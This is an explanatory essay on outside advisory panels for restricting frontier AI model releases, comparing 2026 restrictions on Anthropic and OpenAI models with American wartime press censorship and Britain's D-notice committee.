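# Outside advisory panels and restrictions on the release of frontier AI models

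## What does an outside panel advise on when a model's release is restricted?

An outside advisory panel is a group of people from outside an organisation who give it advice that it is free to reject. AI companies and governments can consult one when they restrict the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A release restriction limits what the model will produce, who may use it, when it comes out or whether people can download it. Withdrawing a model after release also counts. Governments and scientific bodies have used outside advisers in wartime press censorship and in disputes over dangerous research, but the practice is new in AI and there is little direct evidence about it.

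The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of what a panel could advise on. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had trained the model and did not plan to make it generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

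Anthropic had to decide whether the danger was real and went beyond what people could already do with other tools. It also had to decide who should get the model and on what terms, how much to publish about flaws that nobody had yet fixed, and what would end the restriction. For many of these flaws it released only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. It planned to end the restriction once it had better safeguards, which it meant to try out first on a less dangerous model. Whether the danger is real is largely a technical question, but expertise in computer security does not tell anyone how to choose who gets the model when a bank inside the programme gains protection that a bank outside it lacks.

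Anthropic made the decision itself. It mentioned continuing discussions with US officials but named no outside panel. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, after what the company called close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. These were mostly stakeholders, meaning people or groups with an interest in the decision, rather than neutral experts. The partners' advice may have been excellent, but they had early use of the model and a share in up to $100 million of free credits.

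### Three later decisions

Anthropic next offered much the same abilities to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a government order to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the order under export-control powers and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were US citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone.

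Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the statement, officials had described, only orally, a narrow "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and other public models could find the same minor flaws without one. This account deserves some caution because Anthropic had just lost its main product. On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards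 before launch, but the decision was made by the Commerce Department, and neither the department nor Anthropic is on record as having consulted an outside panel.

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June but at first offered them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the government requested this limit. According to Quartz (2026), the request came from two White House offices, those for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, and the government was approving partners one at a time, with 20 in the first group. OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* reports that by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, had run additional tests and the Commerce Department had approved the launch.

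It is harder to say who made that decision. OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026), and the federal review of new models before release, set up by an executive order in June, was voluntary too. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) suspects that companies throughout the summer judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying, and that seems right. OpenAI kept formal control of the release, while officials had something close to a veto over its customers. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the reporting on it mentions an outside panel.

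The last of the four is Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the pause had recently begun. It is to last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous requests and answers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage. In the same essay, Amodei also announced a six-week delay in training the company's next model, and some of the news coverage confused the two. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes them. The training delay doesn't limit anyone's use of an existing model, though it will presumably push back later launches.

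Anthropic made this decision too, and Amodei presented the finding about the classifiers as the company's own. Evaluators from outside organisations, including the testing group METR, now work inside Anthropic, but the passage on the pause does not credit them with it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider can check the schedule for the training delay and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Both objections apply equally to the release pause.

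No outside panel is publicly known to have been involved in any of these four restrictions. A company acting alone imposed two of them, and the other two were imposed under government pressure or orders.

### What each restriction costs, and whether it can be undone

The mildest restriction limits what the model will output. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse certain requests for help with cyberattacks, and a classifier checks answers as the model produces them. In higher-risk cases, the system can stop mid-answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and it withholds the answer if the larger model finds a problem. Repeated flags can lead to a review of the user's account. These safeguards can also block legitimate users, because the first steps of repairing a flaw and exploiting it look much alike. Anthropic admits that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad, and it keeps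 users' data for 30 days to catch abuse.

Test scores capture some of the performance lost to these safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and on a set of scientific research tasks the public version scored only slightly lower than the vetted one, 74.6% against 75.3%. Anthropic's comparison gives no score for the public version on cybersecurity, where the safeguards would probably reduce performance most. Filters are the easiest restriction to reverse because a company can loosen or tighten them at any time, but it cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

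Gated access means release to approved users only, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. OpenAI itself objected that the June arrangement kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access in August, chosen by unpublished criteria, and warned that researchers and smaller firms would never have the standing to negotiate their way in. Whoever controls access can widen it at any time, but the first users keep the head start they gained.

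A developer that delays a release loses revenue and some of its lead over competitors. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's estimate that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. The benefit of delay is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Such a delay therefore gives defenders limited time, and its value depends on how they use it.

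A model's weights are the settings it learns in training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's filters. A developer can publish withheld weights later but can never recall the copies once it has published them. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, but it will be just as strong a reason a year later. While the weights are withheld, outside researchers cannot study the model's inner workings, and customers depend on a supplier who can cut them off.

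Withdrawing a model after release disrupts the customers who depend on it. The June order named foreign nationals, but American businesses lost the models too, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the practical impact was broader than the directive's target. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the federal government over its loss of access. The models went offline on a Friday evening and came back in under three weeks, but customers may take longer to trust them again.

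### The path of a decision

If Anthropic had put its April decision to a panel, the members would first have needed test results, reports from outside testers, and a comparison with what existing models could already do. Many panels would fail for lack of such evidence. In June, the letter gave no reasons and officials conveyed evidence only by word of mouth, so advisers to Anthropic could have said very little of use about the government's case.

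Somebody must also decide what to ask the panel. A panel asked only whether a model is dangerous is likely to say yes, which leaves open what to do about its release. A panel can give more useful advice if asked whether about fifty organisations should have the model now, while everyone else waits for better safeguards. Answering that question requires different members, including some who know what happens to the organisations left waiting. De Mooy proposes that a government review should end in one of a fixed set of outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. A panel that had to choose from such a list would at least produce advice that somebody could act on, though it couldn't recommend an option missing from the list.

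The panel then gives its advice, ideally with its reasons and any dissent, to whoever has final authority over the decision and is accountable for it. In April this was Anthropic. Some arrangements add a duty to respond, which requires the decision-maker to answer the advice publicly and explain any departure from it, because otherwise a company can ignore its panel without saying so.

Publication comes next, and practice in 2026 varied widely. Anthropic issued a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and test results, for a model it was not selling. It had never done this before, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days. De Mooy reports that the White House, by contrast, said it would keep its framework for reviewing models secret.

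Finally, a panel can advise on when to review the restriction, either on a set date or when a condition is met. Anthropic's November pause has a condition, better classifiers, but no announced end date, and nobody outside the company judges whether the condition has been met. A panel could be useful here because the staff who imposed a restriction, or who are losing money by it, are poorly placed to judge when it has achieved its purpose.

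### Auditors, boards and regulators

People often group advisory panels with other bodies that examine release decisions. An auditor reports whether a company's conduct or claims meet a standard, while a panel can consider whether the standard itself is any good. Embedded evaluators are more like auditors, but their role is still unsettled. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks who would decide what a company's risk report must contain and whether it is good enough, and adds that the companies have not offered full employee-like access because they want to protect their trade secrets.

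The standards have mostly been voluntary codes, which are published rules with no legal penalty for breaking them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safety conditions for releasing its models, was a voluntary code when the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* pointed out that Anthropic judged its own compliance. The company could also change the policy at will.

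An advisory panel's advice affects a decision only if the decision-maker finds it persuasive or would find it embarrassing to reject. The panel lacks the powers of a board of directors, which is part of the company, owes it legal duties and can overrule or dismiss its chief executive. A regulator is outside the company, like the panel, but has legal authority, as the Commerce Department did in June.

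### Two kinds of capture

That weakness is meant to keep the decider responsible, but the arrangement can fail in two ways. Capture of the decision occurs when the panel, or one interest on it, in effect makes a decision that belongs to someone else. For example, a panel of software vendors could keep competitors out of a gated programme because the developer never dared to overrule its objections. Capture of the panel occurs when the decider or an interested party controls what the panel is asked, learns or says. For example, a company could show its advisers only the tests that its model passed and then advertise their approval.

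Researchers outside the companies already worry about capture. When OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight of such choices. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he also asked how to use third-party evaluators "without these companies just capturing regulation for their benefit". Both kinds of capture can affect the same panel. A company that picks friendly experts and publicises their independence may find that it can't reject their advice the first time they disagree with it.

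## How did outside advisers shape American press censorship in the Second World War?

From 1942 to 1945, nearly every newspaper and radio station in the United States withheld military information at the request of the federal Office of Censorship. The agency could not fine or jail anyone who refused. It had one director with final authority, a voluntary code, and a board of outside advisers from the newspaper industry. These features make it a useful precedent for a panel on AI releases, although the advisers did more to spread the director's decisions than to shape them.

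### One director, one superior

On 8 December 1941, the day after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt put FBI director J. Edgar Hoover in temporary charge of censorship. Congress passed the First War Powers Act on 18 December, and Roosevelt founded the Office of Censorship by executive order the next day (McDaniel, *The War on Words*, 1972). Its director, Byron Price, came from the Associated Press, where he was executive news editor, and answered only to the president.

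The army and navy had wanted something much tougher. According to Sweeney's *Secrets of Victory*, in November 1941 they argued for an organisation staffed by officers, while the attorney general, Francis Biddle, insisted on a civilian, preferably a newspaperman. Before Price took the job, he asked who his boss would be, how well he would be protected from interference, and whether press censorship would stay voluntary. Before the United States entered the war, he had turned down an army publicity post when he learned that he would share the work with a general, saying that "there is no such thing as joint responsibility."

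The executive order gave Price "absolute discretion" over letters, cables and calls that crossed the border, but no power over what Americans printed or broadcast at home. Twelve days after Price published his code, Roosevelt addressed the domestic press and radio in a letter that told him only to coordinate their voluntary efforts.

### The official boards

Roosevelt's order also provided for two boards, neither of which included outsiders. The Censorship Policy Board consisted of the vice-president, the secretaries of war, the navy and the treasury, the attorney general, the postmaster general and the heads of two government information agencies. The Censorship Operating Board consisted of officials from the departments with a stake in intercepted mail and cables. Frank Walker, the postmaster general, chaired the Policy Board. He told Price that he didn't know what it was for and that it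 would never meet unless Price asked.

Price did consult the board in May 1942. He had asked Biddle a minor legal question about radiotelegraph companies, and Biddle had replied that Price could lawfully take control of every commercial radio station in the country. Price didn't want to, but he knew he would be blamed if a station gave away a military secret after he declined. He sent the board a memorandum with arguments on both sides, then told the members at the meeting that he opposed a takeover. He argued that it would need thousands of trained censors and that the stations would never return to private hands.

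The board agreed with Price. It also agreed to keep Biddle's opinion secret, which Price called a "club in the closet" in his notes. According to Sweeney, Price had planned from the start to reveal his view only at the end and then ask for a vote of support. So he was hardly looking for advice, but the board's support protected him because the departments most likely to attack his decision had now endorsed it. An AI company could use an outside panel in the same way.

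### The newspaper board

Price invited five associations of publishers and editors to send representatives to a separate council. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Censor's Adviser* (1942) lists them: the American Newspaper Publishers Association, the American Society of Newspaper Editors, the National Editorial Association, the Inland Press Association and the Southern Newspaper Publishers Association. The council, which called itself the Editorial Advisory Board, first met in February 1942. It grew to as many as thirteen members and met seven times during the war.

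The code was already in force when the board first met. Price and his two deputies had drafted it by updating the First World War code and consulting government and military officials. The board advised on how to run the system. At its first meeting, it urged Price to ask newspapers to play down Japanese broadcasts about prisoners of war, and he did so the next day. In May it rejected a proposal for regional censorship offices, which some newspapers wanted, because different offices might give different answers and editors could already telephone Washington at any hour.

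Its most useful idea was to train editors and publishers to explain the code to small papers in their regions. Forty came to Washington in April 1942 for confidential briefings, and Price called them "missionaries". One was Tom Keene, a newspaper publisher in Elkhart, Indiana. That autumn a weekly in his state interviewed two survivors of the aircraft carrier *Wasp*, whose sinking the navy was still hiding from Japan. Keene contacted editors in nearby towns. At least four daily papers knew of the story, and none reprinted it.

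Price appears to have taken the board's advice on all of these matters, where he and the board wanted the same thing. What to keep secret was more contentious, and the clearest outside influence on that question came from Eric Hodgins, an executive at TIME who was not on the board. In June 1942 Price added a request to the code to withhold premature news of diplomatic negotiations. Critics took this as protection for secret diplomacy. Cranston Williams, a board member, told Price to ignore them, but Hodgins warned Price in writing that he would follow his own conscience if it conflicted with the code. Price eventually narrowed the clause to news of military operations.

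The board's members all spoke for publishers, which left readers without a representative. Publishers did not always want to resist censorship. TIME reported that some asked Price to station censors in their offices so they would not have to worry about getting into trouble. The magazine argued that censorship did the press little harm, and that the real sacrifice fell on the public, who were kept uninformed.

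### How radio chose its own censor

The Dartmouth magazine reported that Price would appoint a similar council for radio, but it is unclear whether that council ever met. According to Broadcasting (1950), a trade magazine, broadcasters did influence the government's radio code, which built on one that the National Association of Broadcasters had written for itself in December 1941.

The radio industry also chose the head of Price's Broadcasting Division. Price knew little about radio, so he asked the directors of five radio trade associations to deliberate until they had a candidate. They unanimously proposed J. Harold Ryan. Price had never met Ryan but offered him the job without hesitating. Ryan managed a company with five radio stations. His brother-in-law, George Storer, owned the company and was also interim president of one of the five associations.

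This looks like industry capture, since broadcasters in effect appointed their own censor, but the results were less bad than the procedure. Ryan's code was stricter than the one for newspapers, partly because a broadcast reaches a listening enemy at once. It discouraged unscripted programmes that gave the public access to a microphone, because a spy could use them to pass a message. Within days, Broadcasting (1942) reported that a trade group opposed the ban on quiz shows. Price also kept the power to overrule Ryan. Price had been more careful with the press, where he chose John Sorrells, who came from the newspaper chain that owned the main rival of Price's old news agency, so that neither agency could suspect favouritism.

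### The code in use

Price issued separate codes for press and radio on 15 January 1942. The five-page press code covered troops, ships, planes, fortifications, war production, weather, and photographs and maps. Its general section included the president's movements. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942) told its readers that anyone could write to the office for a copy.

An editor who was unsure whether to publish a story was supposed to ask himself whether he would want the information if he were the enemy. If he was still unsure, he could telephone the office at any hour. By the end of the first year, the office was receiving fifty to sixty such inquiries a day. It could advise against publishing a story but could not forbid it. Price told reporters that "all we can do is request", according to a wartime news report reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*.

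A newspaper could print anything, even about a subject on the list, if an "appropriate authority" released it. This was an official responsible for the matter, such as one in the navy for a ship or in the Agriculture Department for a crop report. The rule spared Price from judging every secret in government and made officials answer for what they released. But it also let an official hide an embarrassment by declining to release it. Price tried to limit this by letting editors appeal to him. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices* (1943) states that broadcasters may appeal at once against anyone else's unreasonable request, and that more appeals would avoid much confusion.

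The rule also left editors and censors arguing over what was already public. Early in 1942 the Buffalo *Courier-Express* reported that a local factory was preparing to build a new fighter plane. Its managing editor protested that people were discussing it openly in the streets. Sorrells replied that an enemy agent hears all sorts of talk but can't be certain until he sees it in print. But Price allowed papers to publish almost any story that had originated overseas, because the enemy could already read it there.

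The only formal penalty was to name the offender publicly, and Price used it once in forty-four months. In May 1942 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to Washington in secret. The office telephoned newspapers and news bureaus in the capital to say that only the White House could release news of the visit. A gossip columnist on the *Philadelphia Daily News*, who had not seen the message, reported it. After Molotov had left, Price thanked the press for its silence and named the paper that had broken it. The paper's publisher suspended the columnist. Sweeney thinks Price wanted a minor, clear-cut case as a warning to everyone else.

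### How well did editors comply?

Price had to organise more than 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weekly or semi-weekly papers and 925 radio stations, by McDaniel's count. The office employed 14,462 people at its peak in February 1943, but most of them read mail. Voluntary censorship used less than one per cent of the office's staff and budget.

Sweeney finds that there were thousands of violations, nearly all from ignorance or carelessness. No print journalist and only one broadcaster deliberately broke the code after learning what it required and why. Small weeklies broke the code most often because they had few staff to read the mail from Washington. One Texas broadcaster had locked the code in his desk because he thought it was confidential, and asked permission to read it to his employees. The missionaries were a sensible way to address such problems.

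Price's staff also reviewed the stories that editors had submitted from April to June 1942 and found that the editors had followed the censors' advice every time. Among individual newspapers, the *Chicago Tribune*, which detested Roosevelt, had submitted the most stories, with 56. The *New York Herald Tribune* submitted 45 and the *New York Times* 26.

These figures show that editors complied, not that the censorship worked. Editors who asked for advice were presumably the most willing to take it. Nobody recorded the stories that editors dropped on their own, and the number of ships saved as a result can't be counted. In his final report, Price said the voluntary system had worked as well as compulsory ones, according to the Evening Post's *Must Be Limited* (1945). He was not a neutral judge, and compulsory systems were not the only alternative, since Britain also censored its home press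 on a voluntary basis, according to MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*.

### The weather

The weather rules had a clear military purpose. Weather over North America generally moves from west to east, so an enemy who knew the conditions at a few inland points could forecast those on the Atlantic coast. The office gave the example of rain in El Paso, high winds in Kansas City and snow in Detroit. From these three reports, a submarine crew could predict where there would be fog or rough seas a day or two later.

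Radio stations could therefore broadcast weather forecasts only in emergencies. Newspapers could print official forecasts for their own state and up to four neighbouring ones, within 150 miles. Baseball announcers were not supposed to say that rain had stopped a game. The office wrote to the distributor of Eleanor Roosevelt's newspaper column because she repeatedly mentioned the weather on her travels.

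The rules soon produced absurd results. Around Easter 1942, heavy snow fell on both Washington and New York. Because the *New York Times* ran a story about the traffic in Washington, the limit on distance prevented it from reporting the snow in New York on the same day. *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio* (Summers, 1942) includes several such complaints from the trade press, including one about a "secret" tornado.

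McDaniel considers the radio rule justified but the newspaper rule illogical, because a spy who read a forecast in the paper would still have to get it to a submarine before it went out of date. Many publishers agreed and complied half-heartedly. The *New York Times* argued that press and radio needed identical rules because printed secrets could also cross the border. McDaniel's argument is stronger for weather information, which loses its value within days, but the *Times* would be right about the design of a ship.

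Price dropped most of the weather limits in 1943, when German submarines had become much less of a threat off the American coast. He could do so quickly because the limits had a stated reason, which had weakened. A restriction on an AI model would be easier to lift if whoever imposed it had written down at the start which danger it was meant to reduce.

### Where the success story weakens

President Roosevelt was the only official whose requests Price could not tell editors to ignore. The code covered Roosevelt's movements, and there were good security reasons to hide the route of a wartime president's train. But reporters also kept quiet about his many trips to his family home at Hyde Park, which suited him because he liked his privacy. No adviser could tell him that a particular journey needed no secrecy.

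The *Chicago Tribune* case showed that a newspaper that breached the voluntary code risked prosecution. The *Tribune* had been the most diligent newspaper in the country at submitting stories for advice. But on 7 June 1942 it published an article on the Battle of Midway with so much detail about the Japanese fleet that a careful reader might have guessed that the navy was reading Japan's coded messages. Papers published by the National Security Archive list a memorandum on the article by one of Price's press censors, dated the same day. The government considered prosecution under the Espionage Act, the only time it did so over a journalist's breach of the code, but a grand jury declined to indict.

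Price had other means of pressure. Early in 1942 the *March of Time* newsreel included footage of a sinking American tanker. He threatened to use his power over international communications to deny the film an export licence, and its makers cut the footage. Radio stations depended on federal licences, and the postmaster general could take away the cheap postal rate that many publications relied on. Editors did argue with Price and sometimes won, so Arthur Krock of the *New York Times* slightly overstated the case when he later remarked that voluntary censorship had come to have the force of imposed censorship. But editors knew that Congress or the military might impose something worse if the voluntary system failed.

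Atomic research was harder to keep secret, because anyone who read a list of forbidden subjects could infer what was being hidden. In 1943 Price's office sent editors and broadcasters a confidential request to avoid atomic energy and related topics; scientists had their own arrangements for withholding papers. The press largely cooperated, though with some leaks, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Office of Censorship*. The columnist Drew Pearson knew about the bomb many months before its first test and never revealed it. Some published stories were more serious breaches than the one about Molotov, but Price named no offenders. Naming them would probably have drawn attention to the secret.

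Censorship could also endanger the people it was meant to protect. Late in 1944 Japanese balloons carrying bombs began to land in the western states, and Price asked the press not to mention them. One of the bombs killed six people in Oregon on 5 May 1945, and even then newspapers did not disclose the cause. The official report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war* describes the press's compliance as complete. The public received a general warning only later. The secrecy probably denied Japan useful information, but people in the balloons' path had not been told what to avoid.

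Price also failed to limit censorship to military secrets. He insisted in his final report, as TIME noted, that censorship must serve only to deny dangerous information to the enemy. Yet in April 1942, when a fight between black and white soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey left three dead, the army kept the story off the radio with his office's support, and newspapers printed it the next day. One of his former senior officials told McDaniel that such news would have given the enemy material for propaganda, a rationale that could justify censoring almost any bad news. A board of newspaper publishers was not well placed to object on behalf of black soldiers.

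The navy's concealment of its losses came closest to breaking the system. The navy took 65 days to announce the sinking of three American cruisers, while Australia announced the loss of its own cruiser in the same battle after ten. The Harvard Crimson's *Senseless Censors* (1942) contrasted the cooperative mood of January with the anger of Washington correspondents in October. That month Arthur Hays Sulzberger, publisher of the *New York Times*, sent Price a message that his paper might lead the way in breaking the code if official secrecy became too great.

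Price took the threat to Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, and told him that the code faced open defiance. King promised to release more information. Roosevelt had already asked him to do so, possibly with the congressional elections in mind, so the newspaper's threat was not the only cause. But no known advice from the Editorial Advisory Board had a comparable effect. Sulzberger had influence because he could abandon the agreement and lead other papers to do the same.

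### How far the comparison reaches

In 1942, a newspaper editor who held back a story lost it to a rival who didn't, a problem AI developers would recognise. The Buffalo *Courier-Express* dropped an article on radar at the office's request, then saw the competing *Evening News* print a similar one without asking. The *Courier-Express*'s editor complained that the paper that followed the rules was the one that suffered. Editors would accept a great deal of restraint if it applied to everyone, and Price succeeded in large part because he treated them alike.

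Most of the other conditions were different. American editors wanted their country to win the war and saw themselves as part of the effort. AI companies may all want to avoid disaster, but they disagree about how likely it is and what would cause it. Some of their strongest competitors are also in China, where an American panel could not send missionaries.

There were also thousands of publishers, and no single one mattered much. Five associations could speak for most of the daily press without any member controlling the advice. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a council of them would be judging its own members' products, and each member would have enough influence to block a rival or protect an ally. With so few companies, it is easier to see who is complying, but one refusal could defeat the whole arrangement.

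Wartime censors usually knew what they were protecting. The navy, for example, knew where its ships were, so it could say whether a story was accurate and whether printing it would do harm. No official knows a new AI model that well. Its developer learns what it can do by testing it, often incompletely, and outsiders depend on the developer for access. An "appropriate authority" for AI would therefore need its own testers for its approval to mean much.

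Editors also had less to lose than AI developers do, because they could usually print a withheld story later. A developer that holds back a model gives up revenue and its lead over competitors, so courtesy and the fear of bad publicity are less likely to be enough to make it comply.

Everyone involved also expected the war to end. Price stopped censoring in August 1945, when Japan surrendered. *Executive Order 9631* (Truman, 1945) abolished the Policy Board on 28 September and set 15 November as the office's last day. Secrets about a convoy had expired much earlier, when the ships reached port, but dangerous abilities in an AI model have no similar expiry date.

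## What does Britain's committee of editors and officials show about voluntary restraint?

Britain's press committee of editors and officials dates from 1912 and still meets, while Byron Price's board of American publishers and editors lasted less than four years. The British committee, now called the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee, issues notices asking editors not to publish certain military and intelligence secrets. Most people still call these D-notices, and editors don't have to comply with them. AI developers who wanted someone to consult before a release could copy much of this system, though it failed badly in 1967, when officials withheld information from their own adviser.

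### From 1912 to the wartime censors

According to the history on the DSMA Committee's website, the Admiralty and the War Office wanted to stop newspapers from printing anything a future enemy could use. Their officials met representatives of the press associations on 13 August 1912 and agreed to form a joint committee. It had two secretaries, one from the War Office and a Mr Robbins from the Press Association, a national news agency. A department that wanted to keep something out of the papers contacted Robbins. He sent editors a notice once the committee's members had agreed to it, which gave the press members something close to a veto.

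They also set conditions. Officials had to promise to ask for silence only on matters that really affected the national interest. Later that year, officials wanted to extend the arrangement to news that papers had obtained from outside the government. The press side agreed on condition that each department named a referee whom editors could consult, and that editors stayed free to criticise policy.

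During the First World War, a government Press Bureau took over the committee's work and used its channels to reach editors. *Press Bureau, D Notices, and Official Control of the British Press's Record*, a study of the more than 700 notices from those years, concludes that most protected dangerous information but several went further than any plausible security threat justified.

In 1939 the government suspended the committee, and the Ministry of Information issued notices instead. The History of Government blog's *Chaos and censorship* (2014) recounts that on 11 September French radio wrongly announced that British troops were attacking. A D-notice had covered all news of the British force since its first landings a week earlier. But news agencies had already spread the claim around the world, so the ministry's officials saw no further military value in silence and took the matter up with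 the War Office. In the confusion, censors suppressed a story that the ministry was supposed to have vetted. The Conversation's *World War II began 75 years ago with censorship chaos* says this is why the ministry lost responsibility for censorship on 9 October, though the ministry later regained it.

Cyril Radcliffe, a lawyer who became the ministry's director-general, described the mature system in an account published by MOI Digital. No regulation allowed the government to forbid a story or even to demand to see it. But newspapers had a reason to submit their copy, because the censor's stamp protected them from prosecution for helping the enemy. The government prosecuted newspapers no more than half a dozen times in the whole war.

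Officials had drawn up the first list of sensitive subjects without the press, and Radcliffe thought it covered "most activities known to man". By the end of 1939 the two sides had revised it together, and the ministry had limited censorship to facts that would help the enemy's war effort, which excluded news that was merely embarrassing or depressing. The ministry broke this rule once, in 1942, when other departments pressed it to stop foreign correspondents' dispatches that might cause "grave disharmony" with allies. The Foreign Office then tried to ban whole subjects, and in April 1944 the ministry gave up the power. Radcliffe concluded that nobody was wise enough to use such a vague discretion well.

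He also thought the government had recruited the wrong censors, mostly retired officers with hardly any working journalists. He preferred lawyers, plus a few journalists who knew how a newspaper worked. But different censors would not have solved his main problem. The navy, army and air force had the last word on what counted as a security matter, and in practice "an ounce of security" seemed to outweigh "a ton of general public advantage".

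### The cable-vetting story

When the committee returned in 1945, the press insisted that the government provide the secretary and pay to distribute the notices. Editors were content with the first appointee, Admiral George Thompson, because they had dealt with him when he was chief press censor and trusted him. By 1967 the secretary was Colonel L. G. Lohan.

On Thursday 16 February 1967 Chapman Pincher of the *Daily Express* asked Lohan about a story he was working on. Pincher had learned that the security authorities regularly examined private cables and telegrams leaving Britain. Lohan replied that no D-notice applied. The two men later disagreed about how much Pincher had told him. Lohan remembered talking about Post Office telegrams for a few seconds, while Pincher remembered telling him everything.

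Officials at the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the security services thought that two D notices applied to the story, one from 1956 on secret intelligence methods and one from 1961 on the interception of foreign communications. They told Lohan to stop the story. Hansard's *The D Notice System*, the record of the later Commons debate, contains the attorney-general's account of what followed. He was defending the government, but the times he gave are precise.

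Lohan had lunch with Pincher on Monday 20 February and came away thinking he had persuaded him. Pincher promised to tell him what the editor decided. Shortly after six that evening, the *Express* decided to publish. Pincher spoke to Lohan at 6:30 without mentioning the decision, and at seven Lohan reassured the committee's chairman, Sir James Dunnett. When Lohan learned of the decision, at about 9:40, the presses were already printing the Glasgow edition. He then told the *Daily Mail*, which had been holding the same story for nearly a week, that it could go ahead.

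At 12:45 am the editor of the *Express* accepted that the story breached the notices and ordered it out of the paper. Five minutes later he heard that *The Times* and the *Mail* were printing it, so he put it back. Like the editor in Buffalo who lost his radar story in 1942, he would hold back only if his rivals did.

Prime Minister Harold Wilson told the Commons that day that the *Express* had clearly breached both notices. He appointed an inquiry of three privy counsellors, senior figures trusted with government secrets, led by Radcliffe, by then Lord Radcliffe. They reported in June that the wording of the 1956 notice seemed to cover cable vetting, but that people had long read it more narrowly in practice, so it would not be right to call the article a breach. The opposition leader, Edward Heath, pointed out that the whole D-notice committee, including its officials, had shared the narrow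 reading. The inquiry also found nothing seriously inaccurate in the article, although it established that the vetting was an old practice, not a new one.

Wilson rejected the main finding. His statement of 13 June (Hansard, 1967) accompanied the report, most of the evidence and a White Paper giving the government's reasons for disagreeing. He said that no satisfactory security system could operate if matters stayed as Radcliffe had left them, but he accepted most of the proposed reforms, including a clearer position for the secretary and new wording for the notices. A week later, the attorney-general ruled out prosecuting the *Express*, its editor or Pincher (Hansard, 1967).

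Formally, this was a good example of a duty to respond, because Wilson published the advice with his reasons for departing from it, and Parliament debated both. But the inquiry had been judging an accusation Wilson himself had made, and he overruled the inquiry in his own favour. A company that promises to answer its panel's advice in public could do the same if the advice concerned the company's own conduct.

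Lohan resigned. In *Slandered out of business* (1967), he called his life since 16 February "a special little hell". A civil service board had questioned him over conflicts in the evidence. According to the University of Warwick's *Britain's Watergate*, Wilson smeared him with fabricated accusations.

Lohan had made mistakes, but officials had also put him in an impossible position. They did not invite him to a critical meeting about the story. The Spectator's *The Lohan affair* quotes Radcliffe's view that Lohan should have been there, since they were relying on him to stop publication. Had he attended, they would also have learned that he doubted whether the notices applied. Instead they told him, in effect, just to say that the notices applied. In the Lords debate, which Hansard also records, one peer warned against letting an official stop an embarrassing article on his word alone.

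The committee's press members knew little more. Jack Dicker, who had represented newspaper owners on it for twelve years, told the inquiry that the committee received too little information about the Security Service to write a notice on its work (The Spectator, 1967). Wilson later conceded that the secretary's post should probably always have required full security vetting (Hansard, 1967). In June 2026, American officials were asking Anthropic for the same kind of trust when they described a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards only orally.

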